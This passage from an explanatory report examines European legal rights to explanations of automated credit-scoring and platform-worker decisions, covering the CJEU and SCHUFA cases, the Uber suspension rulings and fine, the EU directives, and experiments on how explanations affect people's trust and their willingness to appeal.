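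In CK's case, the explanation may not even have described the right score. The information she received suggested that her credit was very good, but the phone company had refused her because of a rating so poor that she counted as unable to pay 10 euros a month. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the explanation was plausible but apparently unfaithful, and it looked wrong only because it did not fit the refusal.

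CK went back to court to have the 2019 ruling enforced, and the administrative court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the agency still had to disclose. The expert's list included the personal data that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the agency would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Viennese court asked the CJEU whether EU law required this much disclosure, and what should happen if some of the information was secret.

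### The earlier dispute over the GDPR

Lawyers had argued since 2016 about whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contained a right to an explanation. Article 22 restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. When it allows such decisions because of a contract or the person's consent, it guarantees human intervention and a chance to contest the decision, but it does not mention an explanation. Recital 71 does, but recitals belong to the preamble and do not create rights by themselves. In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi concluded that the GDPR entitled people at most to a general description of how a system works. Selbst and Powles replied that year that the "meaningful information about the logic involved" required by Article 15(1)(h) must be information people can use to exercise their other rights.

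The CJEU's judgment of 27 February 2025 is much closer to the view of Selbst and Powles. The court followed the advice in *Opinion of Advocate General Richard de la Tour* (2024) and held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. It argued mainly that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The right therefore exists chiefly to let people contest decisions, whereas the American duty to give reasons was also meant to help applicants improve their credit.

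### Why a formula is not enough

A company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. The CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. Most people could not use either. But a company may not refuse to explain a decision because the calculation is complicated. The American CFPB took a similar position on complex credit models in 2022 but later withdrew its guidance.

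Under the judgment, therefore, neither the agency's letter nor the expert's formula alone is a sufficient explanation. The judgment doesn't specify what kind of explanation between the two would be enough. CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release, summarises the requirement as letting people understand which of their data the company used and how. The agency also had to explain why the result it had reported to CK was good when the one the phone company had received was bad.

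The CJEU suggested that a national court could find it sufficient for a company to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. In the invented example, the agency could tell the customer that with an address rated 75 instead of 15 she would have scored 75, above the required 60. This counterfactual explanation would hardly help her get the phone contract, since few people would move house for one. But it would give her a reason to contest the refusal, because she could argue that her address has nothing to do with whether she pays her bills.

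A company that gives a counterfactual can choose which change to report, and Huang and Grote's warning about this applies in Europe too. The agency could truthfully tell the same customer that she would have got the contract if her age had been rated 75 instead of 60, and leave out the address. The CJEU's suggestion does not require the company to report the most revealing change. Because it is only a suggestion, a company may also choose another form of explanation if it is clear enough.

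People can check for errors in their data under a different part of Article 15, which entitles them to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Someone like Aisha, whose bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio, can look for the mistake in that copy without waiting for an explanation of the score. CK was also entitled to see the credit profile the agency had sent to the phone company. These rights resemble the American right to a credit report, but they apply to any organisation that holds the data.

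### Who decides what is secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would reveal a company's trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's in each case and decides how much that person may see.

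This procedure differs from the one in Loomis's case, where the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided that a defendant could do without the COMPAS formula although the judges had not seen it either. In the EU, the person who balances the interests should at least know what the secret is, and may also be able to compare the explanation with the real calculation, which CK could not do. The Viennese court had asked whether the information must be full enough for CK to verify it herself. The CJEU did not include such a requirement in its answer, so she may still have to rely on an official to notice a false explanation.

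The CJEU interprets the law but leaves the national court to decide the dispute. The case, which concerned a contract that would have cost CK 120 euros a year, therefore returned to Vienna more than five years after she had first won.

### When a score is itself the decision

Article 15(1)(h) gives a right to an explanation only for automated decisions of the kind that Article 22 restricts. For years this limit worked in credit agencies' favour. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026), a commentary on the German cases, describes how banks referred refused customers to SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, which replied that it only supplied a probability and that the bank had made the decision. SCHUFA says it holds data on about 68 million people, almost the whole adult population of Germany.

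On 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. A customer whom a bank refuses because of a low SCHUFA score therefore still has a right to an explanation from SCHUFA, even if a bank employee signed the refusal. If the employee weighed the score against other evidence and could easily have decided the other way, calculating the score may not count as an automated decision.

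German law had long protected the calculation as well. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the Bundesgerichtshof, treated the formula, the weighting of its elements and the choice of comparison groups as trade secrets under the law of that time (Blasek, 2025). Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, complained that after the CJEU's rulings the German civil courts mostly carried on as before and found new arguments for their old position. According to Janal, private credit agencies in France are not allowed to collect any data on consumers.

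### The judgments of 21 October 2026

Three weeks later, the Federal Court of Justice decided four cases brought by people who wanted SCHUFA to explain their scores. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the leading case. In October 2023, SCHUFA had sent a man a table of all the scores about him that it had passed to its customers in the previous twelve months. Each score came with a probability that he would meet his obligations, and with ratings between "++" and "--" for groups of data such as earlier payment problems, recent credit activity and the length of his credit history.

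For enquiries from a single bank, the man's probability in the table ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent, and the letter did not explain why. SCHUFA calculates such probabilities by comparing a person's data with groups of people who had similar data in the past, according to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026). It also used separate scores for different industries, so there may have been a legitimate reason for the variation. But the man could not tell from the letter whether the figures differed because of different types of contract, new data or a mistake.

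The regional court in Chemnitz rejected this part of his claim. The higher court in Dresden partly agreed with him and ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weights of the criteria that affected his score most and to explain how meaningful the score was. SCHUFA appealed in all four cases, and the Federal Court of Justice set aside the orders against it and sent the cases back to Dresden.

SCHUFA won mainly because the Dresden court had not checked whether the scores had harmed anyone. The Federal Court of Justice held that a score counts as a decision with significant effects only if another company relied on it decisively in dealing with the person. The Dresden court must now determine whether this happened for each score. The claimants must also reword two of their demands, because the phrases "most strongly" and "how meaningful" were too vague for an enforceable order.

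The requirement may not cover the base score, the general percentage that SCHUFA calculates for people who request their own data. In the leading case it was 20.22 per cent. SCHUFA maintains that it calculates the base score only for the person's information and never sends it to banks or shops. If the Dresden court finds that this is true, nobody can have refused a contract because of the base score, and SCHUFA will not have to explain it under Article 15(1)(h), even though it was the number that consumers were most likely to know.

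The Federal Court of Justice made it much easier to prove that a score led to a refusal. Six higher regional courts had set strict standards of proof, which seem nearly impossible to meet for someone who cannot see inside the bank. A claimant now has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company, or one connected with it, made an unfavourable decision at about the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive, unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. Pointing out that banks have a legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves is not enough, since that duty does not show how much weight a bank gives the score in practice.

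For anyone who gets past this stage, the judgments set a high standard for the explanation. Pfitzer reports that the 2023 letter would not have been enough. SCHUFA would have to explain the criteria by which it rated each group of data "++" or "--", how it weighted the groups against each other, and why scores differed so widely. It could not refuse simply by claiming that the answers would reveal a trade secret. As in the Austrian case, a court or data protection authority would have to examine the alleged secret and weigh the interests.

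However, the court ruled that the GDPR gives nobody a right to information on how scientifically reliable a scoring model is. In Huang and Grote's terms, Article 15(1)(h) helps people contest a particular score but doesn't require SCHUFA to justify the model. A customer who is refused credit could therefore learn that a short credit history lowered her score without seeing any evidence that people with short histories pay less reliably.

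### An explanation only after harm

Hubrig welcomes the presumption about refusals but objects to the rest of the reasoning, under which people must be refused a loan or a flat before they can find out how SCHUFA weights their data. In Hubrig's view, this turns a right to know about and control the use of one's data into a way to limit damage afterwards. A couple who plan to apply for a mortgage next year have good reason to ask now why their score is low, but they have not yet been refused a loan.

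Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) had adopted the same restriction on 11 June 2026, in the case of a man who had asked a credit agency for an explanation in 2021. A mail-order company had looked up his score in April 2019. The company's system could automatically refuse customers payment by invoice or instalments if their score was too low. A lower court had considered that enough, because the score was an important factor in how the company treated its customers.

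The agency asked the Verwaltungsgerichtshof whether it was enough that the agency might "somehow, somewhere, at some time" have contributed to an automated decision about the man. The court held that it was not enough. The lower court had established that someone looked up the score, but not that the company had then refused him anything. Without a specific decision and its effects, he had no right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h), so the Verwaltungsgerichtshof set the judgment aside.

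The German presumption would probably not have helped him. It links a score to a refusal, but he would first have had to show that he was refused. More than seven years had passed between the enquiry and the judgment, and he might have had trouble proving what happened at the checkout.

Hubrig's objection is strong for people who want to plan ahead, but somewhat weaker for those who suspect an error in their data. They can demand a copy of the data at any time, because that right does not depend on an automated decision, and the copy may show a wrong address or someone else's unpaid bill. They still will not know how much the entry affects their score, or whether SCHUFA treats a correct entry unreasonably.

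A new German rule on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, took effect on 20 November 2026. It lists restrictions on the data that companies may use for scores. However, the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a joint position of the German data protection authorities, concludes that the section applies directly only to automated decisions within Article 22. The authorities want companies to consider these restrictions for other scores too, when deciding whether they may process the data at all. This gives some protection to people who have not been refused anything, but it does not entitle them to an explanation of their scores.

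### SCHUFA's score with twelve criteria

The four German cases concern letters from 2023 and a scoring system that SCHUFA has been replacing. Blasek describes six industry scores that drew on more than 250 criteria. In March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a single score of 100 to 999 points, based on twelve published criteria. SCHUFA presents the new score as transparent and says that consumers can add up their own points. The score is therefore close to the kind of interpretable model that Rudin recommends, and it applies to nearly all adults in Germany.

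Consumers' reactions have been mixed at best. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), analyses complaints people brought to local advice centres between March and May 2026. Many had been rated very good or outstanding under the old system and were now rated only "good", "acceptable" or even "sufficient", although their finances had not changed. One man had more than 300,000 euros available and no debts, but scored 695 and felt the score had damaged him.

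These were the most striking cases from the advice centres, and the vzbv warns that they do not show how common such problems are. People who were satisfied with their new score had no reason to visit an advice centre. The report records how consumers saw their scores and does not test how well the scores predict defaults. Some of the disappointment would be expected whenever a company replaces one model with another, because two models of similar accuracy can give the same person different scores.

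The complaints are more useful as evidence of what people do with a simpler model. Several people objected to particular criteria. One consumer complained of losing points for regularly comparing prices and switching providers. Another asked, "What has my flat got to do with my finances?" A third pointed out that giving points for the age of a person's oldest credit card disadvantages the young and anyone who has never needed a card. A 22-year-old felt that SCHUFA was treating ordinary features of his age as risks.

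Under the old system, people could not have made most of these objections, because they would not have known which of more than 250 criteria had counted against them. Publishing the criteria has therefore allowed a public argument about whether they are reasonable. But the objections are about whether the model is justified, and the Federal Court of Justice gives consumers little help with that. SCHUFA may have excellent statistics showing that people who have recently moved default more often, but Article 15(1)(h) does not require it to show them to the man who asked about his flat.

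Some consumers still could not work out why their rating had fallen. A person from Saxony complained that it was unclear which factors had led to the change and how to improve the score. Others who wrote to SCHUFA got general remarks about the procedure or no answer. The published criteria are supposed to let anyone add up the new score, but they explain only that score. To explain the drop, SCHUFA would also have to explain the old score, whose calculation it had kept secret.

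Correcting a wrong input is the simplest way to contest a score, but even that can be difficult. One man noticed that SCHUFA had the wrong move-in date for his address, and time at an address is one of the twelve criteria. By his account, SCHUFA would correct the date only if he paid for an official certificate of residence, and would not tell him where the date had come from. He had found the error and knew that it affected his score, which is more than Glenn Rodríguez managed with COMPAS. The remaining obstacles were a fee and an unhelpful complaints process, and a better explanation would not have removed either.

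### Three European rights compared

Two newer EU laws also contain explanation rights. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in 2023, covers most consumer loans up to 100,000 euros. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risk and classes those that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except systems that detect fraud.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | AI Act, Article 86 |
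|---|---|---|---|
| Which decisions | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | Decisions based on the output of a listed high-risk AI system, with legal or similarly significant effects |
| Who must explain | Whoever controls the processing, which can be a credit bureau | The lender | The organisation using the system |
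| What they must explain | The logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| Applies from | 25 May 2018 | 20 November 2026 | 2 August 2026 in the original Act |

The directive covers cases that the GDPR may miss. Suppose a bank uses a SCHUFA score and its own neural network to assess a customer, and an employee then reads the file and genuinely decides to refuse credit. SCHUFA could argue that its score was not decisive, and the bank could argue that its decision was not solely automated, so the customer might get no explanation from either under the GDPR. Article 18 of the directive applies if the assessment involves automated processing, even when a person makes the decision. The bank would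 therefore have to explain the assessment, as part of a wider right to human intervention. It must also tell a refused customer that it used automated processing and how she can contest the decision.

CK would gain little from the directive, which does not treat an ongoing service as credit merely because the customer pays in instalments. An ordinary monthly phone contract is such a service, so she would still depend on the GDPR.

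Article 86 of the AI Act could help where a phone company's employee decides with the aid of an AI score because, like the directive, it does not require the decision to be solely automated. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so in credit it will probably be used mainly to cover such gaps. The affected person must also consider that the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. SCHUFA could also dispute whether a fixed table of twelve criteria is an AI system, since the Act, like the OECD, defines such systems by their capacity to infer how to produce outputs. The more transparent score might therefore fall outside the Act's right to an explanation.

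In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The postponement would cover the article that defines which systems are high-risk, but not Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of high-risk decisions. A refused borrower could therefore have that right but no settled way to show that it applies to her case.

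The wording of the three provisions also suggests that they require different explanations. A "main element" of a decision could be a late payment or a high level of debt, so a letter much like an American list of reasons might satisfy Article 86. The GDPR's "logic" requires more, as SCHUFA's experience shows. The directive also covers the risks of the automated processing, which could include the possibility that the model is wrong about people with unusual files. No court has yet interpreted Article 18, and a lender might try to comply by giving every applicant the same paragraph, which would repeat the fault of "equal weighting".

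### Whether existing methods meet these standards

Computer scientists often present their explanation methods as a way to comply with such laws, but they have seldom asked lawyers for their views. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), Laura State and colleagues showed legal experts and practitioners explanations of an automated credit decision and asked them to assess the explanations against the GDPR, in an online questionnaire and follow-up interviews.

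The experts found the explanations hard to understand and thought that important information was missing. A refused customer would probably find them harder to understand than a lawyer who specialises in the subject. The experts also raised the conflict of interest that Bordt and colleagues describe between a company and the customer it has refused. The study collected opinions about one invented case, so it doesn't show what a court would accept. But it suggests that a company could apply a well-known method correctly and still fail the CJEU's requirement of an intelligible explanation.

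The words "actually applied" raise another problem for feature attribution. The Federal Court of Justice wants SCHUFA to explain how it weights groups of data against each other. A points table contains such weights, and SCHUFA's twelve criteria can be read from one. A neural network usually has no single weight for each group of data, because the effect of missed payments, for example, can depend on everything else in the file. A lender that called their SHAP share "the weight of missed payments" would therefore be describing a quantity that its network does not contain.

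Counterfactual explanations fit the CJEU's suggestion better. But they don't tell the applicant which other data the lender used, so one counterfactual would probably not be a complete answer. A lender with a neural network could list the data it used and add the results of several reruns with changed data, including any reruns the applicant asks for. This answer would be intelligible, and every statement in it would be correct. The European courts have not yet had to decide whether it would also describe the "principles" of a calculation that nobody designed.

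The methods in these disputes appear to have been much simpler. The expert in CK's case expected to find a formula with a value for each factor, and Blasek gives logistic regression as an example of a statistical procedure SCHUFA could use. In Burrell's terms, the customers faced secrecy rather than complexity. A court that obtained either calculation could run it on the customer's data and compare the result with what the company had told her. In CK's case, an expert could have done this very quickly.

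## Uber drivers: automated suspensions and human review

A ride-hailing company can block drivers with a calculation even simpler than a credit score. It averages the stars that passengers give a driver and blocks her account if the average falls below a cut-off chosen by people. Anyone with a calculator can apply this rule, but a driver who has never heard of the cut-off is no better able to object than if a neural network had blocked her.

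Suppose a company averages each driver's last 100 ratings and blocks anyone below 4.60. Samira has 89 ratings of five stars and 11 of one star, which average 4.56. Two of the one-star ratings are for another driver's trips, which the app recorded under her name. Without them her average would be 454 ÷ 98 = 4.63, and she would have kept her account. To find this out, she needs to know the cut-off, how many ratings count, and her own ratings, and a message saying only that her account is inactive includes none of these.

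### The fine of August 2026

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), announced that it had fined Uber 824,990,000 euros over automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, summarises the findings in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The EDPB reports that Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers who were suspected of fraud or whose ratings were too low, and permanently blocked those whose ratings stayed low. The signs of fraud included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

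The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French regulator, CNIL, on behalf of 171 drivers. The Dutch regulator, the AP, took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) gives "the complete absence of human intervention" as the reason the suspensions counted as automated. The AP could reach this finding without showing that the software was complicated or had made mistakes.

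The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions. PPC Land, a trade news site, takes the AP to mean that telling a driver about the deactivation is not enough.

Uber has appealed, so a court may still reduce or annul the fine. The company told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never made them permanent without human review. It also denied ever automating permanent deactivations, which contradicts the AP's finding on low ratings. ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) quotes Uber's description of the practices as "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". The AP agrees that they have stopped.

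Uber considers the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. But that figure covers one year and one reason for deactivation. It does not include drivers who lost income because the software flagged them for suspected fraud, and the AP has not published how many there were. The AP calculated the fine from Uber's worldwide turnover, which was about 44.5 billion euros in 2025. The fine is about 1.85 per cent of that, and the legal maximum is 4 per cent.

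None of the money goes to the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers request their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

### What makes a decision "solely automated"

The AP based its main finding on Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions with significant effects and also mattered in the credit score cases. Cutting off someone's earnings is clearly a significant effect. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) notes that a company may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

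Disputes over Article 22 tend to be about the word "solely". If any human involvement were enough, a company could avoid the article by having someone click "confirm" on every case. In 2017 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities therefore required meaningful involvement and "not a token review". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a March 2025 draft, the AP added that reviewers must use this authority when a case calls for it.

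### Two reviewers in Kraków

The AP's findings concern suspensions that it says were made without human involvement. Uber had human reviewers for permanent deactivations over fraud, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on their role on 4 April 2023.

Uber sent four drivers, three from the United Kingdom and one from Portugal, messages saying that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud and that the decision was final. *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, notes that only one message described what the driver had supposedly done. Uber's fraud detection software, ERAF, had applied dozens of rules to the drivers' data. Uber argued that its risk team in Kraków then investigated each case by hand, and that two employees had to agree before it deactivated an account. A lower court had accepted this as meaningful human involvement in 2021, according to De Clercq's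 *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

The Court of Appeal disagreed in the cases of the three drivers who had received the vague messages. Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers. It concluded that the review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation given by Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer.

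The driver who had received a detailed message lost. Uber had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, which the court thought made real human involvement plausible enough.

It seems right to give an interview so much weight. Two employees who read only what the software has collected can easily repeat its mistake, whereas a driver accused of an unnecessary detour can tell them that the road was closed. But an interview doesn't prove that the employees would have overruled the software. Many of the hospital clinicians who received advice from a deliberately biased model followed it, though they too were free to ignore it.

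The share of fraud alerts that the Kraków team had rejected would have been better evidence, since a team that never rejects an alert adds nothing. According to *April 2023*, WageIndicator's summary of the judgment, the court did not even have examples of the team speaking to suspended drivers before deciding whether to deactivate them permanently.

The judgment was about how Uber had made its decisions, and it did not clear the three drivers of fraud. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate drivers wrongly accused of fraudulent activity* (2021) reports that another Amsterdam ruling, in April 2021, ordered Uber to reinstate five British drivers and one Dutch driver. The British drivers had argued that mistaken information from Uber's technology led to the accusations. The six drivers won by default because Uber, which said it had not known about the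 case, did not attend the hearing, so the court never heard its evidence.

### What drivers won and what Uber sent them

On the same day in April 2023, the Court of Appeal decided two cases about access to information, one against Uber and one against Ola, another ride-hailing company. The drivers wanted to know, among other things, how Uber matched them with passengers and set fares, and how Ola calculated the probability that a driver was committing fraud. The court granted most of the requests. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers' rights including by unfair automated decisions*, the court treated assigning rides, setting prices, rating drivers and calculating fraud scores as automated decisions under the GDPR.

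Drivers are therefore entitled to know which factors a company considered and how it weighted them "at an aggregate level", as Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the rulings. The information must be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for the decision. The court adopted this standard almost two years before the EU's highest court confirmed a right to an explanation in the Austrian phone contract case.

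Uber and Ola objected that the information was a trade secret. Uber also warned that drivers could use it to get around its fraud checks. This concern is reasonable, because dishonest drivers could keep their detours to 1.9 kilometres if they knew the software reported those over two. But Uber could tell a driver which trips looked suspicious, and why, without revealing the exact limit. The court similarly held that withholding everything was disproportionate, since the companies could protect their secrets by disclosing only part of the information.

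Six months later, two of the drivers still had no explanation of the automated part of the decision. The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), which backed their case, describes the dispute in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. Uber had sent them more information about the human review, which the Court of Appeal had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing meaningful about the factors or logic behind the software's decision. On 5 October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Uber had not complied and owed the drivers 584,000 euros in penalties, plus 4,000 euros for each further day of delay. The judge thought Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" about its business model.

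The obstacle to explanation was again secrecy rather than complexity. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Uber was unable to explain ERAF, and a program that applies dozens of rules can normally record which of them a driver's trips triggered.

Drivers also faced more basic obstacles. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens objected in its *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023) that Uber had provided its guidance notes to drivers only in English and had answered requests for personal data in a form that was not easily accessible. That decision imposed an earlier fine of 10 million euros, which Uber is also contesting.

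In April 2026 the AP published a 31-page draft of guidance on explaining automated decisions and asked for comments. According to PPC Land, the draft covers how far trade secrets can limit an explanation and how general explanations differ from specific ones. For Samira, a general explanation would be that the company blocks drivers whose last 100 ratings average below 4.60. A specific one would give her own average of 4.56 and the ratings behind it. She needs the ratings to find the two misrecorded trips, and the cut-off to tell whether they matter.

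### When a person makes the decision

The Court of Appeal limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions, so the driver whom Uber had interviewed also lost the claim for information about the software. The ruling gives companies a good reason to use real reviewers, but a driver may learn less about the software when a person makes the final decision, even if that person relied heavily on a fraud score.

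Metikoš criticises this limit. He argues that people also have an interest in an explanation when an algorithm played a crucial supporting role in a decision, and that the wording of the GDPR allows a broader reading. The Austrian data protection authority adopted such a reading in 2020, when it granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, largely closes this gap for people who work through apps, whether they are employees or self-employed. Article 9 requires platforms to tell workers the main parameters their automated systems use, how important each one is, and the grounds for suspending an account. Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. The platform must give the people who oversee its systems the training and authority to overrule the software,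 and may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so, because employees who fear trouble for contradicting the software are unlikely to do it often.

Article 11 of the directive gives workers a right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports. If the platform suspends an account, it must give written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect. The worker can discuss the facts with a contact person and ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, pay compensation.

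Under these rules, Samira would receive written reasons on the day she lost access, and so would a driver the company had interviewed first. The reasons could still be too vague to help her, but she could ask for the ratings behind her average, and the reviewer would have to answer precisely.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. They were still doing so in August, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026). Because a directive is addressed to governments, a driver in a country that missed the deadline cannot normally enforce it directly against a private company.

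### Human review before or after the decision

When she announced the fine, Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, argued that a human should have looked at the decisions first. Her argument follows from reading Article 22 as a prohibition, which a company must obey even if nobody complains. An alternative is to let software decide and provide a human reviewer to anyone who asks for one afterwards.

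The United Kingdom has moved towards that alternative. On 5 February 2026, its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Rijo explains that companies may now automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards, though stricter rules apply to sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The safeguards include telling people about the decision, letting them respond, and giving them a way to contest it and get human intervention. A British platform could therefore let its software block Samira immediately, without first showing that automation was necessary for her contract, and have an employee review her case only if she objected.

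The European Commission proposed a smaller change to Article 22 in November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would list the conditions under which companies may make automated decisions. It would also state that a company may rely on automation alone even if a person could have made the decision. This would largely remove an argument regulators can make now, that automation isn't necessary for a contract because an employee could have looked at the case.

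According to PPC Land, the AP's analysis of Uber would have been different under the proposed text. That is plausible for the finding on automated decisions, but the finding on missing information rests on a separate article. The proposal would also leave in place the Platform Work Directive's requirement that a person decide on suspensions. The proposal had not become law by August 2026, when PPC Land described Article 22 as in flux, and in October Rijo still described the existing article as the rule in force.

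Human review on request helps only people who know they can ask for it. In a survey that the AP published in April 2026, almost 40 per cent of people living in the Netherlands were unaware that the law lets them ask for a person to step in after an automated decision about them. Blocked drivers have more reason than most people to find out, but they have to do so while losing income.

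## Experiments and interviews with people who receive automated decisions

Suppose Samira, the blocked driver in the invented example, knows that she can ask for a human review. The explanation she received may affect whether she does. A list of her ratings could show her that two of them belong to another driver's trips, while a courteous paragraph about how carefully the company assesses its drivers could persuade her that asking is pointless.

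Researchers have measured whether people who receive automated decisions feel fairly treated, understand the decision, intend to appeal, and succeed if they appeal. The same explanation can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another.

### Explanations and the wish to appeal

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants were told how the AI worked, others were told how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. The ResponseSource press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026) gives the average answers on seven-point scales. Confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one, and emotional trust was 2.72 without an explanation and 3.60 with one. The intention to appeal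 was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among participants told how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those told how it had reached its recommendation.

The midpoint of the scale is 4, so people with an explanation still leaned slightly towards appealing. But a drop of almost a full point would matter if it carried over to real courts.

Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, thinks explanations work partly by signalling that the court respects people's need to understand. In the team's analysis, feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust. That figure is less certain than the averages, because the researchers assigned explanations at random but could not assign how respected people felt. Someone who came to trust the court for another reason might also have reported feeling respected.

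### Accepting a sound ruling or giving up a good case

The fall in the intention to appeal could be beneficial. A defendant who learns that the court considered the right facts may correctly conclude that an appeal would cost money and fail. Courts would also have more time for appeals that deserve to succeed.

It could equally mean that explanations dissuade people from challenging wrong rulings. A court can show respect while making a mistake, and a plausible explanation may not be faithful. If people mainly respond to the courtesy of an explanation, explanations will discourage those with good cases as much as those with bad ones.

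Either reading could produce the same averages. The table shows this with invented numbers for 1,000 rulings, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Wrong rulings appealed (of 100) | Correct rulings appealed (of 900) | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Explanation that helps people judge the ruling | 70 | 270 | 340 |
| Explanation that only reassures | 34 | 306 | 340 |

Each explanation reduces appeals from 500 to 340. Compared with no explanation, the helpful one leads people to challenge 20 more of the wrong rulings, and the reassuring one leads them to challenge 16 fewer.

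An experiment could tell these apart by varying whether the ruling is correct as well as whether the court explains it. Each participant would get a case file, for example one showing a single previous conviction. In half the cases the ruling would rest on that record, and in the other half it would wrongly assume three convictions. The researchers would then calculate

(appeal rate for wrong rulings − appeal rate for correct rulings) with an explanation, minus the same difference without one

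For the helpful explanation in the table, this is (70 − 30) − (50 − 50) = 40 percentage points, and for the reassuring one it is zero. The experiment should also vary how specific the explanation is, because participants could notice the mistake if they read "three previous convictions" but not if they read only "criminal history". Appealing should cost participants something, such as part of their payment, so that the researchers observe a choice instead of an intention.

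*It seems smart but it acts stupid* describes an experiment with part of this design. Participants estimated jail time in 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI, and the researchers varied both the AI's accuracy and whether its explanations resembled human ones. Human-like explanations had no general effect on trust, but they increased trust in the accurate AI. This is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that human-like explanations don't make people trust every adviser more. But the participants were using the advice and had 20 cases in which to judge it, while a defendant usually has only one.

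The choice between the two readings also depends on what appeals are for. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes the instrumental value of appeals in correcting errors from their intrinsic value in respecting the dignity of the people involved. The calculation above measures only the correction of errors, but a person might reasonably want a hearing even if she expects to lose.

### Reasons with no content

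If courtesy matters, even an explanation that contains no information should make a decision seem fairer. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested this at a Max Planck institute with 4,250 people, recruited to match the German population by age, gender and education. Participants read three letters in which public authorities rejected other people's applications. One was a refugee's request to move, one was for a daycare place and one was for admission to a master's programme. Participants rated the fairness of each decision and of the applicant's treatment from 1 to 7, and Henning and Langenbach averaged the two ratings.

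The letters differed in the reasons they gave. In the daycare case, some told the mother, Ms L., only that the city could not offer her child a place. Others added that the city allocates places according to "the applicable regulations", which is true of any lawful decision. A third version gave the general rule that places depend on the capacity of the chosen centres. The most specific versions added either that her chosen centres were full or that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away. Half the participants read that a person had made the decision, and the other half read that it was fully automated.

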